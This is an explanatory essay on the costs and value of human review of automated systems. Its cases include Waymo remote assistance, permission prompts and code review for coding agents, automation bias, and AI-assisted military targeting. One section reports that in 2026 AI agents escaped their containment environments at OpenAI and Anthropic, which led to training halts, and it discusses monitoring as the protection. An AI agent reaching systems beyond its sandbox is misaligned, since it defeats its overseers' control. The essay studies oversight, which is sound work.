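All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. A case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, casts doubt on that. According to Markey's office, the board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out and was picking up pupils.

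The car's ability to reject advice is a weak safeguard in such a case. A car requests help when its software has low confidence, so the software has little basis for overruling the answer. It can reject an instruction to drive into a wall, but whether a bus is loading is the kind of fact it needed help to determine.

Markey's staff wonder whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, since a bus normally keeps its sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second, although the timing could have been unlucky. The staff also ask whether the worker held an American driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its staff abroad. An unfamiliar rule or a careless look would explain the error better than network delay, but the senator's report doesn't establish either.

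One case can't show how often remote workers give wrong answers, or whether they prevent more violations than they cause. The software has also had trouble with school buses. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after cars had illegally passed stopped buses, so removing the remote worker might not make the cars safer around school buses. But the remote worker's case does count against the assumption that a car gets a better decision by waiting for a person.

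### The missing number

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars request help. Without that number, it is hard to tell from the ratio of 70 workers to 3,000 cars how close Waymo is to its limit.

Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about 34 an hour for each worker on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds and cars sent one question per ride, workers would be busy about 28 per cent of the time on average, and one would nearly always be free. At three questions per ride, they would be busy about 85 per cent of the time, and an ordinary rush hour could produce long waits. At one question per hundred rides, they would have almost nothing to do. All three rates are consistent with the public figures.

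The fleet has also grown. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), and over 4,000 about a year later, according to GSMinfo. If 70 workers were still on duty, each would now cover at least 57 cars. Better software might more than offset this by sending requests less often, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

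California's reports on stopped cars could fill part of the gap, but Waymo redacts how long the stops last, as Hatlestad, a climate campaigner, complains. The company released the blackout count voluntarily and reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

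Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and is preparing a bill, Axios reports. If a rule required companies to disclose only the number of requests, the regulator could not tell why that number fell. A company can lower it by making its cars better drivers, or by raising the level of uncertainty at which they ask for help. To distinguish the two, the regulator would also need to know how long the answers took, how often workers disagreed with the car's plan, and what happened when the car went ahead without asking.

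## Human review of software agents

Human review is much better documented for software than for driverless cars, where outsiders can't tell how long a car waits for an answer. Many software teams share code through GitHub, a platform that timestamps every submission, comment and approval. These teams supervise coding agents, which are programs that write and change software by themselves. People can review an individual action before the agent takes it, or the finished change before it enters the product.

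### Permission prompts and code review

A permission prompt is a way to get prior approval for a single action. Before the agent deletes a file or runs a command, it stops until the developer clicks "yes" or "no".

Code review covers the whole change. The agent or the developer submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add edits to the main copy of the code. A colleague reads the edits, may ask for corrections, and approves them. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the edits to the main copy.

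Where a team requires a colleague to approve a change, the review is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, just like the prompt. Unlike a prompt, though, a review lets the agent start its next task at once, so slow reviewers cause unmerged changes to accumulate but don't leave the agent idle.

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lowercase, and a developer assigns the bug to an agent. The fix can be delayed at five stages.

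| Stage | What happens | What the fix waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A colleague describes the fault in the team's list of issues | A developer to take it on or assign it to an agent |
| Writing | The agent finds the faulty code, edits it and runs tests | An answer to each permission prompt |
| Submission | The agent or the developer opens a pull request | A reviewer to start reading |
| Review | The reviewer comments and the author makes corrections | The reviewer's approval |
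| Merging and release | The edits join the main copy, and the team packages it as a new version | The rest of that version to be ready |

Oversight causes the waits during writing, submission and review, and how the waiting is divided among these stages depends on the kind of agent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish agents that work beside a developer, who watches and approves their edits, from agents that complete a task alone and submit a finished pull request. With the second kind, nearly all the human checking happens during review.

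### What experienced users do about prompts

How long a permission prompt delays an agent depends mostly on whether anyone is watching. If the agent needs five permissions to fix the discount codes and the developer answers each in five seconds, the prompts add 25 seconds. If she goes into an hour-long meeting just before the first prompt, they add an hour. She can avoid both delays by letting the agent act without asking.

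Anthropic has published figures on how often users let its own coding agent, Claude Code, act without asking. New users do so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Experienced users also interrupt agents more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a text by Anthropic available from The Greek Courier, reports that users with around ten sessions interrupt 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupt around 9 per cent. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between human inputs. Anthropic explains that new users tend to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they need to.

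The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small, which is reasonable, since even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in ten. A rate per turn is also hard to interpret when turns vary in length. If experienced users give Claude longer jobs, they could interrupt a larger share of turns and still interrupt less often per hour of work. A lack of interruptions may also mean either that the work was going well or that nobody was monitoring it.

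The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns are getting much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A developer who had to approve an action every minute would need to stay for all of a 45-minute turn and would gain little by delegating the work.

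All these figures describe how long the agent works or how often people step in. There seems to be no published measurement of how long agents wait for permission. Users may switch off prompts because the waits annoy them, or because of the approval fatigue that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

### A company that demanded twice the output

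*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of code review, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software to businesses and does not limit its developers' use of commercial AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the developers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

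The company's developers reached the goal of doubling their output in the tenth month. The average active developer authored 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The order to double output seems to have had little effect by itself. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

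He et al. found few signs that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. After accounting for all company-wide changes from month to month, He and colleagues estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.

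The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before the order | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
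| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Silent approvals, in which a reviewer clicks "approve" without commenting, stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled over the same period, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

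The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. That is a little generous, because the share of pull requests that were not merged rose by two-thirds. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they do not measure slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

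### What happened to review time

He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging or closing. They also waited about 15 per cent longer for a reviewer to start, although their authors had submitted them slightly sooner.

Reviewers wrote about 9 per cent more comments on the AI-written changes but did not ask for more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have gone more into reading and discussion than into revising. AI-written changes were also usually longer, with a median of 66 lines against 41, so the size-adjusted figure probably understates the delay reviewers experienced.

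Careful review became slower across the company and only partly recovered. At first, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were merged within about 63 hours of the first edit. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. These times include writing the change as well as waiting for review. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. It fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful review and, late in the study, began to let software approve some of them, rather than because people reviewed faster.

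It is less clear that reviewers had run out of time. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the surge, which is a light workload, although a few people did far more. To keep comments on 39 per cent of all pull requests, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many. But the reviewers were also developers, and the company measured their output by merged pull requests, which may have contributed to the shortage of careful review.

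### Review at other companies

As He and colleagues acknowledge, AI is unusually likely to raise output at a company with unlimited AI tools and a public target. There is less evidence from other settings, but it is consistent with theirs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These answers are impressions, and respondents may blame AI for a workload that was growing anyway.

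*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports counts from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

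Many reviewers now use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of the 2,590 developers surveyed had used it for review. Interviews suggest that they did so partly because the number of pull requests was growing.

Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the review queue for long. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had about 14 per cent more work after their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. Human-written pull requests that it reviewed merged sooner, but people submitted more pull requests at first, and bots kept submitting more and larger ones. Easier review seems to have led to these extra submissions.

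### From more code to more releases

After a change is merged, it still has to be released to users. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. In the results that MIT Sloan publicised in September 2026, commits (sets of related edits that a developer records together) rose by up to 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

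The 180 per cent rise in commits and the 30 per cent rise in releases cover different tools. Demirer and colleagues calculated the first figure by adding separate estimates for autocomplete (which suggests code as a developer types), agents that work beside the developer and agents that work alone. The second figure leaves out agents that work alone because they have no estimate of how those agents affect releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 145 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

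| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agent beside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agent working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | No estimate |

Colleagues review code after someone submits a pull request, so their review can't directly explain losses that occur earlier. With autocomplete, nearly all of the loss occurs before submission. With agents that work beside the developer, the gain falls from 109 to 65 per cent before submission and from 65 to 20 per cent afterwards. On these figures, formal code review could account for at most about half of the difference between commits and releases. Human checking may also cause some of the earlier loss, because developers often read an agent's code before they submit it.

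Review also doesn't account for all of the loss after submission. A release can contain one merged change or fifty, so a team that releases monthly can merge more changes without releasing more often. Teams also have to test the combined changes, coordinate with each other and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues don't measure these separately. Their release figures also come from the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool.

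Their economic model puts review, coordination and design together as human effort. Suppose a stage of production receives *A* times as much material as before while people put in the same effort. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete data, the stage's output grows by a factor of

1/∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25).

Autocomplete produced 3.28 times as many lines of code, for which the formula predicts about 54 per cent more edited files. The measured increase was 51 per cent. However large *A* becomes, the formula predicts an increase of no more than 59 per cent in the next stage's output. Review limits total speed-up in a similar way. With agents, output exceeded the model's predictions at several stages. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to do some of the later work as well, such as preparing pull requests.

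Some of the extra software may also have little value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, either in Apple's store or in the other three marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet, and faster code review would help with neither problem.

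### Which changes wait for a reviewer

Review is the limiting step for changes that a team insists on reading closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, such changes took longer in 2026 than before the surge, even though reviewers read a much smaller share of pull requests closely. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or got no human review, and the company could not have doubled its output so easily if each had needed a written comment.

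In old code, the obstacle seems to come before review. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues counted pull requests when developers authored them, whether or not anyone had approved them, so a review queue can't directly account for the difference. AI tools may work less well on old code, or with the older programming languages and frameworks it often uses.

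Permission prompts limit an agent only while the developer keeps them on, and they matter most in long jobs that the developer would rather leave unattended. When an agent fixes a bug in an online shop's discount codes, a test can show within seconds whether the fix works, so a colleague's review may add hours of delay for little benefit. A change to how the shop charges customers' cards is a better use of a reviewer's time, because a mistake could cost the shop far more than a few days' delay would.

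## What hurried or skipped review costs

A reviewer can avoid most of the delay that oversight causes by approving everything immediately. The bank's clerk could click "yes" on each card freeze in two seconds instead of 30, and her queue would disappear. The log would still show that a person approved every freeze, but she would miss most of the mistakes, and somebody would have to spend time fixing them.

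### Why reviewers let errors through

Even a reviewer with plenty of time tends to agree with the machine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions supposedly from an AI program, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent. The radiologists had the whole image in front of them and still followed bad advice, though they may have looked harder if a patient's treatment had depended on their answers.

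Fear of blame can strengthen the bias. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that an officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong will take the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

Repetition also makes people less attentive. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeatedly showed participants the same pop-up window, then changed its text. After many repetitions, participants were about a third as likely to respond to the change as they were after a few. They did better when the window made them interact with the text before continuing, so a small forced delay made the check more effective. The task was artificial, but it closely resembles responding to a coding agent's permission prompts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the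 Loop*, experienced developers take other shortcuts with these agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Attention also fades when there is little to find. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a test in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and reported the rare double steps. They missed roughly one in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second. Such lapses are more of a problem for live monitoring than for prior approval, because the observer gets no signal to look, and they may partly explain why drone operators overlook so many problems. As machines improve, monitoring becomes duller and people get less practice, so a supervisor may be least prepared for a failure when the machine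 is very reliable.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people tire, sending more cases to a busy reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* works this out in a simulation, without testing any people. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Software scores most of them for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who starts out perfect and then tires. After *n* reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

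max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, half of them at the 50th, and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
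|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, reviewing every action is slower and less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. That result follows from the assumed fatigue formula, as the paper acknowledges, and real reviewers may tire sooner, later or in a different pattern. The formula also has no term for rest, so it treats a reviewer as no sharper after a break. The number of dangerous actions that get through is high partly because the author filled the set with hard cases.

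The labels "safe" and "dangerous" are open to dispute. Three AI models playing reviewers with different temperaments agreed only moderately when classifying the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one classed 87 as safe and the cautious one only 45. Two careful people could presumably also disagree about what a review should catch.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known military example of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people there as suspected militants. In the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source says officers were often a "rubber stamp" for the machine. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the person was male.

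At 20 seconds per target, one officer could clear 180 targets an hour. But what the officer checked matters even more than how long it took. According to +972, Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, and it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Checking that the target is male cannot catch the error when the system has wrongly marked a man, however long the officer spends on it.

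The Israeli army disputes this account. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts". The army also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that a strike would be lawful. It told the Guardian that it directs its strikes only at military targets and personnel.

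The army's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do, and the source describes what one person did, so both could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and also finds them at least partly consistent. But the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person's account of their own habits, and nobody has published logs that show how long other officers took. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, careful review was even more necessary, but the finding doesn't show how much took place.

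If the +972 reports are right, the time pressure came from the army's own commanders. As Amoroso and colleagues recount, sources told the magazine that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. At half an hour each, five officers on ten-hour shifts could review 100 targets a day. A list like Lavender's would take more work. Reviewing 20,000 names at the same rate would keep 100 officers busy for ten days. An Israeli intelligence officer said that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Feasibility depends on how many names are on the list and how many officers the army will assign.

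### The school in Minab

The missile that struck the school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school is less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 it had its own website and was active on social media. American military investigators have said that US forces probably carried out the strike, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not released its findings.

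It isn't publicly known whether AI played any part in the strike on the school. In March more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used the Maven targeting system to identify the school as a target. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, attributes the strike to data that was probably outdated. According to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the two main failures were that staff missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that computer systems did not exchange information. These explanations are consistent if the analyst's note recorded that the building was a school and the people choosing targets never saw it.

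Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. The upgrade suggests that Maven could pass on stale information, but it doesn't establish that Maven did so in this case.

It is also unclear whether hurry caused the error, since many of the first day's targets were probably prepared before the war. An officer who carefully compared the strike plan with an outdated file would have found nothing wrong. Someone needed to compare the file with newer information. At fifteen minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, which 25 people could have completed in ten hours each in the days before the attack. They might not have caught every mistake, but this one should have been among the easier ones to catch because the school had a website.

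### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, someone took a second look in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that a report circulating in the American military that spring had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and according to CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air.

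Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the mistake arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting.

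Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that an analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation. CNN's sources did not name these officials, and Keating notes that it is unclear how they found the error. The published accounts mention no automatic check. The story depends on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to CNN's questions.

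A short delay to check the ship would have done little harm, since a cargo ship does not disappear in ten minutes as a missile launcher might. But by the time anyone checked, the military had already committed aircraft and crews. The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and labeling the report as AI-assisted might have prompted commanders to look earlier. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that careless analysts existed long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

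The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify targets. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," said one source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

### When review saves time

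Nobody can convert the deaths in Minab into minutes, but where mistakes mainly cost time, simple arithmetic shows whether review is worth it. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the time lost to each error that gets through, and *r* the time each review takes. Review saves time overall if

*e* × *s* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose the bank's program makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases, and staff spend 480 minutes (a full working day) on phone calls and corrections for each mistake. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the mistakes saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 480 = 2.88 minutes per case, which is more than the two minutes the review takes. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 20 per cent, the same review saves only 0.96 minutes, less time than it takes. The review saves time overall only if the reviewer catches more than about 42 per cent of the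 mistakes.

The table shows outcomes for 1,000 cases, ten of which contain a mistake. The last row assumes that half of the mistakes fall in the riskiest fifth of cases and that the bank can identify that fifth.

| Kind of review | Time spent reviewing | Time saved on corrections | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for every case, 60% caught | 2,000 minutes | 2,880 minutes | 880 minutes saved |
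| Two minutes for every case, 20% caught | 2,000 minutes | 960 minutes | 1,040 minutes lost |
| Thirty seconds for every case, 20% caught | 500 minutes | 960 minutes | 460 minutes saved |
| Two minutes for the riskiest fifth, 60% caught | 400 minutes | 1,440 minutes | 1,040 minutes saved |

A quick check can still be worthwhile, as the third row shows, although here it saves only about half as much as a careful one. The bank does best by reviewing fewer cases carefully. Among the other 800 cases, the error rate is only 0.625 per cent, so a two-minute review saves 1.8 minutes.

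Reviewers also reject some good cases. If this reviewer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 990 good cases and each wrong rejection loses an hour, that adds up to 594 minutes and cuts the net saving in the first row from 880 minutes to 286.

The formula includes staff time but not the time a case spends waiting for a reviewer. If the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, the queueing formula for a single reviewer gives an average of ten minutes from request to decision for a two-minute review. The extra eight minutes may not matter if the case can wait, but if a customer or an expensive machine has to stand idle, the full ten minutes is the figure to compare with the 2.88 minutes saved.

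Checking can also use up the time that a machine was supposed to save. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders longer to decide by detecting nuclear missile launches sooner, as some planners hope, because a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes and officers would have to verify the warning. If the software gained three minutes and verification took five more than before, leaders would have two minutes less. But skipping verification would be reckless, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American launch was false.

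### Who should pay for a halt

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training after AI agents reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them. These halts can support either side of the argument about whether oversight slows autonomous systems.

The idle time can be seen as a delay caused by oversight. The computers could have kept training, but people decided to investigate and add safeguards first. A competitor that ignored the same warning would have lost no time, at least until its own agents caused trouble.

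On the other reading, the halts result from too little oversight beforehand. There would have been much less to investigate if better containment or closer monitoring had stopped the agents earlier, so the lost time belongs under *L* in the formula rather than *r*. Suppose a containment failure stops training for ten days, or 240 hours. A daily check that pauses training for 15 minutes takes about 91 hours a year, so it would save more time than it used if it prevented one such halt every two years.

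The second reading is more convincing for any failure that a routine check would have caught. If no check available at the time would have revealed the problem, the halt was an unavoidable part of learning about it. Outsiders don't know enough about the companies' internal controls to tell how much of the lost time was avoidable. Either way, the companies' delay doesn't include the time other organisations spent dealing with the agents. A company that counts only its own lost training time will therefore invest too little in prevention.

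### How to tell whether approval is real

Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of errors reviewers catch, which an approval log does not record. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose several more informative measures in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, but have not tested them. Banks would record how long reviewers take over each approval, how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes, and how many planted errors they catch.

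Review times are easy to collect, but an average can hide hurried reviews. If the bank's clerk approves 99 freezes in two seconds each and leaves the hundredth open for 47 minutes while she is at lunch, her average is about 30 seconds. The full list of times would reveal the two-second approvals. Even a long review proves little if she spends it checking the wrong thing, as the Lavender example shows.

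A low rejection rate may mean that the clerk is careless or that the program is good. If the program errs in 1 per cent of cases and the clerk catches 60 per cent of those errors, she should reject only six cases in 1,000. Even doing her job properly, she would approve every case in more than half of all batches of 100. A manager who demanded more rejections would get more false alarms.

The bank can measure the clerk's catch rate directly by planting made-up mistakes in her queue, with the software stopping any she approves from taking effect. The test needs many such mistakes. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent, so the bank still can't tell whether she is above the break-even point of 42 per cent. If she catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent, but the test takes 400 minutes of her time.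 The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones, because she will learn to spot clumsy fakes.

If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would require the bank to classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when it is uncertain, even if the software is set to require approval for every material action.

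## Setting limits in advance instead of approving each decision

The bank could set limits in advance, such as a cap of 500 card freezes a day, instead of having a clerk approve each freeze, perhaps by reflex. People would still control the program, but no freeze would have to wait for their approval. The main difficulty is that the situation may change between when people set the limits and when the program acts.

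### What people can fix beforehand

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) describes how soldiers can limit a weapon that nobody can call back after launch. Some limits are physical. A drone carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits are settings, such as the search area, the time of attack, the time the weapon switches itself off and the kind of target. Operators can also load a list of markings that show what the weapon must never strike.

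Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its operators could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. They could also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before an attack. Requiring agreement makes mistakes rarer, but it can make the weapon miss real targets. Tanks cause little vibration on soft ground, for instance, so operators there might have to switch off the vibration sensor.

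Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

### Whether each attack needs a person

Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. Soldiers likewise can't stop an artillery shell in flight or choose which vehicle drives over an anti-tank mine, yet few people would say they have no control over those weapons. For Wood, control over an autonomous weapon requires that its operators understand it well enough to foresee what it will do, that there are narrow limits on where and when it operates, and that it doesn't keep learning in the field.

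He adds that approving each decision can involve less control than setting limits in advance, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, while someone who accepts a program's recommendations may stop thinking altogether. This is a fair criticism of hurried approval, but it overstates the control that advance limits provide, since an operator can also accept a weapon's factory settings without thinking about them.

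*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion. Davidovic sees no important moral difference between choosing one human target on certain evidence and describing a class of targets within an area on equally good evidence. She thinks whether a person should confirm each target depends on which arrangement works better in practice. Her argument relies heavily on the evidence being equally good. An officer who watches a man carry a rocket launcher towards a base has current evidence about that man, while a description written in the morning applies to anyone who fits it in the afternoon.

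By contrast, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that a person should choose or approve every target unless states have agreed on an exception. That person's role is to catch the machine's failures, bear responsibility for crimes, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They call limits on place and time "boxed autonomy" and consider them insufficient unless the box is so small that the operator has in effect chosen the target. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks, but not the British Brimstone missile when it searches a larger "kill box" for targets, although they admit that Brimstone is a borderline case. The Royal Air Force found that an early, purely autonomous Brimstone did not fit its rules for Afghanistan,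 and had the missile modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky object even to a weapon that obeys the law perfectly. They point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, once held his fire because the enemy soldier in front of him was half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks every lawful target in its area rules out such restraint. Commanders could set limits stricter than the law, but they would be unlikely to foresee a case like Orwell's. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might still be justified, and that one imitating human restraint would weaken their case.

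Shany and Shereshevsky would accept a person who can only veto an attack, so their requirement need not make every attack wait for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini usually want a person to approve each attack. They regard the resulting slowness as partly a benefit, because tying the pace of attacks to human reactions makes it less likely that the machines of two hostile states will set each other off and start a war nobody intended.

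### When the situation changes

Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon over a stretch of open country between 2 and 4 AM. At 3 AM, a repair crew arrives with a bulldozer to clear a blocked road. The weapon is still within its assigned area and hours, and the bulldozer matches its description of a target.

According to Wood, the commander remains in control and answers for the risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may have civilians in it. This assigns responsibility but does not protect the repair crew. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, an officer would have to approve the strike. She might recognise the bulldozer if she sees a picture of it, but if she sees only the weapon's label, "tank", she will probably approve. Shany and Shereshevsky's concern would remain even if the vehicle were a tank, because someone watching might see its crew pulling villagers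 out of a flooded house and decide not to attack.

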